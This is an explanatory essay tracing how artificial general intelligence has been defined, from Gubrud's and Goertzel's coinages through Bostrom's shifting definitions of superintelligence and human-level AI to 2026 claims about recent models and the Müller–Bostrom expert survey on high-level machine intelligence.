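# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence, from Bostrom's Formulations to Later Usage

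## What a definition of AGI has to specify, and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose competence is general, unlike narrow AI, which is competent only at the task or in the domain its makers built it for. A chess program is narrow AI, and so is a pocket calculator, even though it is far better than people at arithmetic. Most people who use the term AGI today also require that the system match human ability, but they disagree about which humans and which abilities. There are many other terms for advanced AI systems, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions across 69 terms.

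Depending on the definition, AGI may be decades away or already here. One example is GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

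Astra is AGI in the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and so were much weaker models before it. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he reasons that a language model can attempt an open-ended set of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, so "we got AGI when we started to have language". OpenAI, in its charter, instead reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reviewed the launch evidence for Astra and found that it did not show that Astra outperforms humans at most such work.

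Agüera y Arcas and Bauschard could agree on everything Astra can do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) traces conflicts like theirs to about eight parameters that people leave unstated when they define AGI. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets.

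### The choices behind a definition

The most obvious thing a definition of AGI has to specify is breadth, which is what "general" refers to. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe AGI as AI "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", a definition that *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* lists with about twenty others. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a test near the other extreme, which requires only one achievement, though a complicated one. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI in this sense already existed.

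A definition based on "most tasks" has to specify which tasks count. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the framework Morris and her colleagues published includes neither a list of tasks nor a number at which a narrow system becomes a general one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a more radical objection. It uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem, to argue that nothing is truly general, including humans. This seems to rule out only definitions that require top performance on every possible problem, which hardly anyone proposes.

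A definition of AGI also has to specify a comparator, the human standard a system must meet. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, asks for an agent that can do the cognitive things "that people can typically do". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers, is more exact. As Kahn describes it, the machine must at least match the median of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education or its equivalent, in each of ten mental faculties. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, raises the standard to "most human experts". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and prefers the phrase "powerful AI", requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. A system could meet Legg's first standard years before it met Amodei's.

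*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no human comparator can work, because people differ in education, culture and available tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. The argument looks right about the bare phrase "human-level", insofar as the phrase doesn't specify which people. It has less force against the Google DeepMind proposal, which specifies whom to test and on what. Others could choose different people or tests, but setting any pass mark involves a choice of this kind.

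A definition can also concern either what a system does now or how well it learns. One program might pass the bar exam after training on thousands of past papers, while another fails it but picks up an unfamiliar game in a few minutes. Someone who measures performance would rate the first program higher. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, would favor the second because he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

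Physical work used to be part of the idea. In 1970, computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. The "coffee test", which goes back to a remark by Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That left roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a precondition for generality.

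The choice of which tasks to include greatly affects whether a system counts as AGI. Mollick limits his definition to intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and by that standard he judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. He acknowledges that the definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

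A definition also has to specify whether one system must do everything. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called in 2022 for a single system that succeeds at three or more of five set tasks. Amodei allows for several interacting models. The difference came up within days of Astra's release, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof and that it then used Astra to formalize and check it. AGI Society therefore declines to credit the proof to Astra. It can also be unclear what counts as part of a single system. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with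 the testers' standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

Some definitions of AGI require a capability, while others require an economic result. Morris and colleagues don't require deployment, because law, ethics or safety may keep a capable system off the market. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Definitions also differ on whether the machine must be cheaper than human workers. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed AI researchers since 2016, define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used the same term for a machine that does most human professions as well as a typical human, without mentioning price. A machine that did an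 accountant's job perfectly at ten times an accountant's salary would meet Müller and Bostrom's standard for that profession but not Grace's.

Finally, a definition can set a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't, or it can grade systems by level or score. OpenAI's charter sets a threshold. Morris and colleagues grade systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, an AGI score of 57%. Definitions can also grade breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues sort systems only into "narrow" and "general", and they propose five levels instead.

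Anyone can turn a score into a threshold by choosing a pass mark, so the two forms differ less than they seem to. A threshold is more useful for a contract or a forecast, which needs an event that either happens or doesn't. Researchers tracking progress need a score, because they would lose most of the information if they only waited for a threshold to be reached.

### From human-level AI to AGI

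The goal of building AGI is older than the term. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. For decades, researchers with this goal spoke of human-level AI, meaning AI that matches humans in general ability, but they had no agreed way to tell when they had achieved it. Chess once looked like a possible test. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess.

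Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, offered a broader test in 2005. To pass his "employment test", AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so the test covers physical work as well as office work.

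Nilsson first wrote of programs performing jobs, then decided that the capability to automate them was enough, whether or not any employer did so. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopts Nilsson's employment test as a working definition but concedes that it is a bit unfair, because no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations. The essay defends the test on the grounds that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the exams given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. That makes the employment test partly a test of learning, and Nilsson himself argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" rather than a separate machine for each job.

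The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 article about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. It appeared a year before Bostrom's paper on superintelligence. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Later quotations, including Kahn's, often omit the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition look broader than it was.

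Gubrud's main concern was what would happen to the balance of power once machines could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He wrote that such machines need not be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to their application. He did not expect them to resemble people closely, and thought AI would probably develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". That prediction is surprising to find alongside the first definition of AGI, because much of the later argument concerns the moment when machines match humans.

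AI researchers took no notice of the paper, and the term they use today comes from a second, independent coinage. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him and later helped devise a formal measure of intelligence, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so", while Legg and his colleagues date it to 2001. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but it is usually cited as 2007.

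Goertzel decided against "strong AI", the phrase the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built excellent chess programs, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel wasn't especially fond of "artificial general intelligence" either. He noted that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

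In the book, AGI means systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created. This definition, which launched the term among AI researchers, relies on breadth and learning, whereas Gubrud's and Nilsson's definitions compared systems with humans. Goertzel still says that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Kahn objects that "reasonable degree" is vague and that nobody can tell which problems or contexts count. The definition is indeed close to useless as a test, but it served its intended purpose of distinguishing AGI research from what the book calls "narrow AI", programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars, which made up most of the field at the time.

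Researchers wanted such a line because many felt the field had lost its way. Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue and an attempt "to get back to that original goal". When Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, Goertzel found that many AI researchers privately shared this ambition but kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations. An annual conference began in 2008. Goertzel openly says he also hoped the new term would bring money and collaborators to his own projects.

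Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI at the time and considered the term "a pejorative". She told Scientific American that it arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work towards a machine that could do everything and people who were supposedly wasting their time on limited aims. The titles Goertzel rejected suggest that he had seen this danger, but the gentler label still implied the same ranking. Bryson adds that many of the "narrow" goals, including game-playing, later helped machine intelligence advance. Language models also support her point, because their makers first train them on the single task of predicting the next word in a text, and this training led to the systems that people now argue are general.

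## What Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, human-level AI and AGI

Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote his first paper on advanced AI in 1997, the same year as Gubrud's article. The paper was about superintelligence and didn't use the term AGI. Bostrom defined superintelligence at the outset and kept nearly the same wording until 2014. He also used "human-level AI" throughout these texts, and "AGI" from 2008, but he mostly assumed readers would already understand both terms. "Bostrom's original definition" of AGI could therefore refer to any of several passages, which set very different standards.

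### Superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue".

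No person comes near this standard, because nobody is the best at everything. A superintelligence would have to be much better at physics than the leading physicists and at negotiating than the most skilled negotiators. Bostrom offered no test for superintelligence, and he probably didn't need one. The required margin is so wide that people who disagree about how to measure wisdom could still agree that a machine far outdid everyone at it. A definition that only requires a machine to match people has no such margin, so small differences in measurement can change whether a machine qualifies.

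The mathematician I. J. Good defined a similar idea in 1965, the "ultraintelligent machine", which can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom (2014) quotes this passage in *Superintelligence*, the book that made the subject widely known, and suggests that Good may have been the first to describe an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Like Bostrom, Good uses the cleverest individual as the point of comparison. Bostrom's definition is a little looser about breadth, requiring superiority in "practically every field" instead of all intellectual activities, and it isn't limited to machines. In *FAQ*, which he posted to a mailing list in August 1998, Bostrom (1998) lists a human brain with extra circuitry as one possible superintelligence.

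In the 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they can do things no individual can, because they are not "intellects" and because in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expanded on the first reason, writing that such bodies are "not sufficiently integrated to count as 'intellects'". He also ruled out Deep Blue, because it was smart in only one narrow domain and was not vastly better than the best humans even there.

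Bostrom didn't specify how much integration is enough, and this matters more now that companies run many copies of one AI model as a team. Such a team can hold a real-time conversation, so Bostrom's example would not exclude it. The 2014 book includes groups more readily. It recognizes a "collective superintelligence" made up of smaller intellects, which people could improve by adding members or organizing them better, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book.

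Bostrom also distinguished weak from strong superintelligence. The weak kind has about the same abilities as a human brain but runs much faster. In the mailing-list text he imagined uploading a person by copying their brain into a computer, then running the copy at a thousand times normal speed. The upload would experience the outside world as slowed down a thousandfold and could think a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period. Strong superintelligence is "not only faster than a human brain but also qualitatively superior". He gave the example of a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human's however much someone sped it up. He added that the line between the two kinds might not be clear-cut.

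Weak superintelligence doesn't clearly meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If someone uploaded an average accountant and ran her at a thousand times normal speed, she could study physics for what felt like a thousand years, but it isn't obvious that she would become much smarter than the best physicists. The dog example suggests that speed can't always make up for quality. Yet in a 2005 postscript to the 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that a fast upload "would be weakly superintelligent" while remaining, at first, functionally identical to the original brain.

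The 2014 book keeps the distinction, now called "speed" and "quality" superintelligence, and may answer this problem. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes the book as saying that the different forms are good at different tasks, but each could eventually lead to the others. A fast upload might then build a superior intellect even though it isn't one itself. This is a reason to treat weak superintelligence as equally important, but it doesn't make the accountant smarter than the best physicists.

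### Human-level AI and the brain's computing power

The 1998 paper does not define human-level AI. It refers to "human-level", "human-equivalent" and "human-like" performance without naming any tasks a machine must do or people it must match. It gives a figure for the computing power of the brain, which Bostrom used to estimate when computers could match a human intellect.

Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying four quantities. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal one another. Each synapse carries about 10² signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large groups of neurons often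 have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a different method and reached a figure about a thousandth as large. He compared the human retina, whose job engineers already knew how to do on a computer, with the computing power that robot vision needs to detect edges in an image. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave him 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1,000 per neuron.

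The thousandfold gap between Moravec's figure and Bostrom's amounted to only ten to fifteen years of expected hardware progress at the time. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching Moravec's figure from there would take about six doublings, and reaching Bostrom's would take about sixteen. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, and concluded that the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

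In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, passing Moravec's lower estimate by a wide margin and on schedule, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in "general artificial intelligence". Bostrom had said in the 1998 paper that human-level AI also needed software, so this doesn't refute the paper, but it does show that a hardware figure can't serve as a test of whether human-level AI has arrived. He hoped to get the software from neuroscience, and his "wild guess" was that researchers would know enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years. By 2005, the estimate of the hardware needed had also become less certain. The Blue Brain project, which set out to simulate a small column of cortex in fine detail, implied about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a whole brain, a hundred times Bostrom's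 original upper estimate.

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, repeated the hardware range in different units and came slightly closer to explaining what he meant by human-level. He wrote that half a century of work had produced nothing intelligent in the sense of "the kind of general-purpose smartness that we humans pride ourselves of". He expected a machine modeled on the brain to start out with "the same ability as a toddler to learn from experience" and to need teaching before it reached adult abilities. He didn't say whether such a machine would count as human-level when first switched on or only after it had been taught, so he left open whether the term refers to how well a system learns or to what it can already do.

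The plan to imitate the brain probably explains why Bostrom could leave the term undefined. An accurate enough copy of a human brain would have human abilities, so nobody would need to list them first. Today's language models were not made by copying a brain, so their abilities may not match a person's, and anyone who calls them human-level has to say which abilities they mean.

Bostrom also expected machines to stay near human level only briefly. In the 2000 essay he argued that if computer speeds kept doubling every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching human level, even without better software. (Seven doublings give a factor of 128.) Given that expectation, the exact location of the human level isn't very important.

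### AGI enters his vocabulary

Bostrom wrote about generality well before he used the abbreviation AGI. In 2003 he set aside "domain-specific 'superintelligences'" and said he was writing about "general superintelligence". He used the term AGI in a March 2008 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he remarked that there seemed to be somewhat more interest in "artificial general intelligence (AGI) research" than a few years before. He was naming a field of research and didn't define the term.

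In the same postscript, Bostrom corrected a common impression of the paper. The abstract described "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century. Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that there was also a case against. Overall, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. It would be a mistake to cite this forecast as his early estimate for AGI, which is much easier to reach than superintelligence on most definitions.

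A year later, Bostrom (2009) used the two ideas together in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. The essay answered that year's question from the website Edge, "What will change everything?" Bostrom wrote that it was hard to predict how long it would take to develop "human-level artificial general intelligence". If "general" had already meant human-level to him, "human-level" would have been unnecessary. The phrase suggests that he thought of generality as a kind of competence that comes in degrees, including the human level. His definition of superintelligence in the essay supports this reading, because he now called it "a general intelligence", one far ahead of the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain".

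One phrase in a short essay is weak evidence, since writers are sometimes redundant. But Goertzel, who had popularized the term "AGI", used it in the same way. In a review of Bostrom's book, also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote of "human-level AGI" and "superhuman AGI" as separate stages. Others had already treated "human-level AI" and AGI as the same thing, as MIRI did in 2013 when discussing Nilsson's employment test.

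Bostrom's fullest account of AGI under that name is in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who works on the risks of advanced AI. The chapter circulated from 2011 and came out in a Cambridge handbook in 2014. Bostrom and Yudkowsky called AGI "the emerging term of art used to denote 'real' AI" and referred readers to Goertzel and Pennachin's book. They wrote that nearly everyone in the field agreed existing AI fell short of humans in some critical way. As the name AGI implies, the emerging consensus was that "the missing characteristic is generality".

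Bostrom and Yudkowsky used Deep Blue to explain generality. It "cannot even play checkers, let alone drive a car" or do science, and more skill at chess would not have changed that. They compared programs like this to animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver can't learn to build a hive, while a human can learn to do both by watching. They conceded that human intelligence may not be truly general, since people are better at some cognitive tasks than others, but said it is "surely significantly more generally applicable" than that of other species.

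The animal examples show that AGI in this sense involves learning as well as breadth. A company could bundle a thousand separate programs into one product, including one for checkers and one for driving, and the product would do many more things than Deep Blue. But it would still be like a beaver that also had a bee's instincts, because it could not learn a task that its programs didn't already cover.

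They cared about generality because of safety. Engineers who design a nuclear reactor can list what might go wrong inside it, such as a valve failing or the core overheating, and make each event survivable. Deep Blue was harder to predict. Its programmers were not chess champions, so they could not have known its individual moves in advance, but they could be confident that the moves would tend toward a win, which the rules of chess define exactly. An AGI would act "across many novel contexts that cannot be predicted in advance", and no set of rules defines a good outcome for all of them. This difficulty arises once a system works in situations its designers never considered, whether or not it performs as well there as a person would. That may be why the chapter's description of AGI does not require human-level performance.

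By this description, the leading AI systems of late 2026 look a lot like AGI. One model can write software, explain a contract and play a passable game of checkers, and nobody programmed those skills in separately. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where the environments are unfamiliar by design, are also evidence that it can learn something new. Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived with language models is close to what the chapter implies. But the chapter can also be read more strictly. If generality is *the* thing missing from AI, then a system that has it should not fall short of humans in any critical way, and one that still did would not yet be "real" AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't choose between these readings, and in 2011 they didn't need to, because no existing system qualified under either.

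### The 2014 book

Bostrom comes closest to defining human-level AI in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*. Machines that match humans in general intelligence, Bostrom writes, would possess "common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan", and would use these to meet complex information-processing challenges "across a wide range of natural and abstract domains". This description goes well beyond the toddler example of 2000 because it lists four abilities and specifies how widely they must apply.

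The passage is less exact than it looks. It refers to machines "matching humans", but the explanation that follows contains no comparison with humans. A machine could have an *effective* ability to plan and still plan worse than most adults. Anyone applying the passage to Claude Fable 5.2 or Astra would have to decide how good the planning must be, and whether the system qualifies could depend on that choice. The chapter also quotes a stricter survey definition of high-level machine intelligence, which refers to human professions.

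In the same paragraph, Bostrom uses "artificial general intelligence" as if it meant these human-matching machines. Later in the chapter he equates AGI with what Nilsson called "strong AI", which Nilsson described as the attempt "to mechanize human-level intelligence". So in 2009 Bostrom had needed the words "human-level" to specify which general intelligence he meant, but in 2014 he used "AGI" by itself to mean the human-level kind. He didn't announce the change and may not have noticed it. Most later definitions follow the 2014 usage.

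The book also keeps the contrast between narrow and general systems, again with chess as the example. Bostrom thought it had been reasonable to expect a grandmaster-level program to need abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of its opponent's thinking, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He judged that essentially all systems in use in 2014 were narrow.

Bostrom was more hopeful about language than about chess as a sign of general intelligence. He reported a common view that understanding language as well as a human adult is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Anyone who managed it would, in all likelihood, already have an AI that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be "but a very short step" from one. People who think language models understand language as well as adults do but still lack important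 abilities have to say that the step was longer than Bostrom expected. Others conclude that the models don't really understand language yet. The passage is at least a warning against using a single hard task as a test for AGI, since chess had already failed as one.

Commenting on this chapter, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the post that opened the same online discussion, describes another problem with the phrase "human-level." If a human-level machine must be at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first one will be much better than people at many skills and will seem "very super-human." The alternative is to call a machine human-level when it can compete with a person overall, with its strengths making up for its weaknesses. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense even a microscope might be superhuman. The choice of definition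 matters for current systems because their abilities are uneven. They fall short of the every-skill standard because of their weakest skills, while the overall standard requires a way to weigh weak skills against strong ones, which Bostrom's book doesn't supply.

Superintelligence also got new wording in 2014. Wikipedia quotes the book's definition, by which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Set beside the earlier versions, it looks like this:

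| Text | How much better | Than whom | In what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 paper | "much smarter" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 2003 | "vastly outperforms" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 2009 | "vastly outperforms" | "the best human brains" | "every significant cognitive domain" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted by Wikipedia | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |

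The main change is the comparison with "humans," which could mean typical people or anything that humans can do. The first reading would make the standard much easier to meet than in 1998, while the second would keep it about the same. The rest of the book supports the second reading, because the superintelligence Bostrom describes does more than outperform the average person at most things. The new wording also drops the examples of scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, so it no longer makes explicit that a superintelligence must be good with people. The definition leaves unclear whose interest counts in "domains of interest."

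None of these versions of the definition counts a chess program as a superintelligence, but the reason has changed a little. In 2003 Bostrom could say that Deep Blue wasn't vastly better than the best humans even at chess. Chess programs have kept improving since then. Wikipedia's example, Fritz, is far better than people at chess and fails to qualify only because it is too narrow.

Bostrom still treated the human level as a point on the way to superintelligence. In the book he compares progress in AI to a train that may not stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". The comparison suits his argument, but it assumes that AI reaches the human level at a single point. Systems that surpass people in mathematics years before they can fold laundry don't reach it at any particular time.

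### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's recent papers use the term AGI constantly but define it even less than his earlier ones. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies open to shareholders from around the world should develop AGI under government rules. A footnote defines "transformative AI" roughly as AGI "capable enough" to profoundly affect many sectors of the economy, the labor market and national security "if fully deployed". The paper does not define AGI, although its definition of transformative AI depends on the term.

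The footnote still implies that some AGI could fall short of transformative AI, since it describes transformative AI as AGI that is capable *enough*. That fits the generality sense of 2011 better than the human-level sense of 2014, because a machine that matched people at everything would presumably transform the labor market. The words "if fully deployed" base the definition on what a system could do, so a system would still be transformative AI if a government banned it. In another footnote, Bostrom expects that AGI would allow widespread automation of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military capabilities. Gubrud had similar worries in 1997.

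In September 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reported that Bostrom had told the London *Standard* that the world appears to be "on the track towards" AGI, which implies that he didn't think it had arrived. The article explains AGI as the point at which AI systems become as intelligent as humans, but that wording is Al-Sibai's, not Bostrom's. In February 2026, the media outlet Gulan ran an interview with Bostrom under a headline in which he says that frontier models are starting to become situationally aware and capable of strategic thinking. Strategic thinking is close to the planning he listed in 2014. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, isn't part of any of his definitions.

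Bostrom writes most directly about how to define AGI and superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He writes that "we refrain from imposing precise definitions" on either term, because the paper's considerations don't depend on exactly where the line between them falls.

He seems to be right for the simplest model in the paper. Bostrom supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching the technology has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.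 Bostrom calls the technology "superintelligence" when he introduces the model and "AGI" a few paragraphs later, but the result is the same because the calculation uses only the technology's effect on death rates.

The paper's practical advice depends more on the terms. For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly "to AGI capability" and then pausing briefly before full deployment. To follow that advice, a government or company has to recognize when it has reached AGI capability. If it used the 2011 description, it might decide to pause at the first general-purpose language models, while a standard based on superintelligence could delay the pause until after the most dangerous period had begun. Bostrom says that there may be no specific moment of launch and that he assumes one to keep the model simple, but anyone following his advice would still need a definition of AGI,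 which the paper does not give.

### Which text is "Bostrom's original definition"?

Later authors who cite Bostrom for a definition don't all cite the same one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists his and Müller's high-level machine intelligence among the common definitions of AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* includes the 2014 book in a table of AGI and related concepts, including superintelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats the 2014 definition of superintelligence as the first premise of the book's argument. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also discusses the 2014 book, but the definition it paraphrases includes the 1998 paper's examples of scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. It also objects, fairly, that authors often use AGI and superintelligence interchangeably.

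The 1998 sentence has the best claim to the name, if the name means the first definition that Bostrom himself put forward. He wrote it alone, presented it as a definition, and kept to it, with small changes, for the rest of the period. But it defines superintelligence, so using it as a definition of AGI raises the bar from matching people to far outdoing the best of them in nearly everything. No system of late 2026 meets that standard. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 is almost AGI, but he is talking about tasks that people do on a computer.

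The best candidate for Bostrom's original definition of AGI is his chapter with Yudkowsky. It is the first text in which Bostrom says what the term means, and it came three years before his 2014 book. However, he and Yudkowsky were reporting how other people had begun to use the term. The account of generality may also owe at least as much to Yudkowsky as to Bostrom, if Goertzel is right that Yudkowsky had already put forward nearly all the big ideas in the 2014 book. "Bostrom and Yudkowsky's description of AGI" would be a more accurate name than "Bostrom's original definition".

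Bostrom wrote the 2014 passage on common sense, learning, reasoning and planning without co-authors, and it is closer to what most people now mean by AGI, so it is the better one to quote for his mature view. It can't be his original formulation, because by then he had been writing about human-level AI for seventeen years and about AGI for six.

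## High-level machine intelligence in expert surveys

Bostrom also helped write a definition that is easier to test than his others because it refers to jobs. In 2012 and 2013, he and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who works on AI, asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines this as a machine intelligence able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, later kept the name but changed nearly all of the definition, so HLMI forecasts are hard to interpret without knowing which definition they use.

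### Why Müller and Bostrom coined the term

Müller and Bostrom avoided terms already in circulation, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", because they thought these would associate their questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They also avoided "human-level intelligence", which they called "a rather elusive notion that generates resistance". They used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined by what a machine can do, because it seemed less likely to put people off. Bostrom's 2014 book uses the same definition but expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", although he and Müller had avoided "human-level" in the survey.

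One expert objected to the new wording because they could not say what a "typical human" is, and answered only after being persuaded. The complaint was reasonable, because a typical human can't practice most professions. A machine would need very little skill to perform surgery as well as an adult picked at random. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession, and most respondents probably read it that way, but the definition doesn't specify this.

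In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they should perhaps have explained whether "most" meant most professions or "the professions most working people do". A machine that mastered hundreds of small specialties but could not drive, cook, clean or look after children might be able to do most professions on a list, but not the jobs most workers have.

One merit they saw in defining HLMI by behavior was that a machine that qualified would very likely pass a classic Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A machine that passed the test wouldn't necessarily qualify as HLMI, because it could talk convincingly about plumbing without being able to fix a pipe.

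### The 2012–13 survey

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and got 170 answers, or 31%. They asked each person to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist". Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". These were the median answers:

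| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
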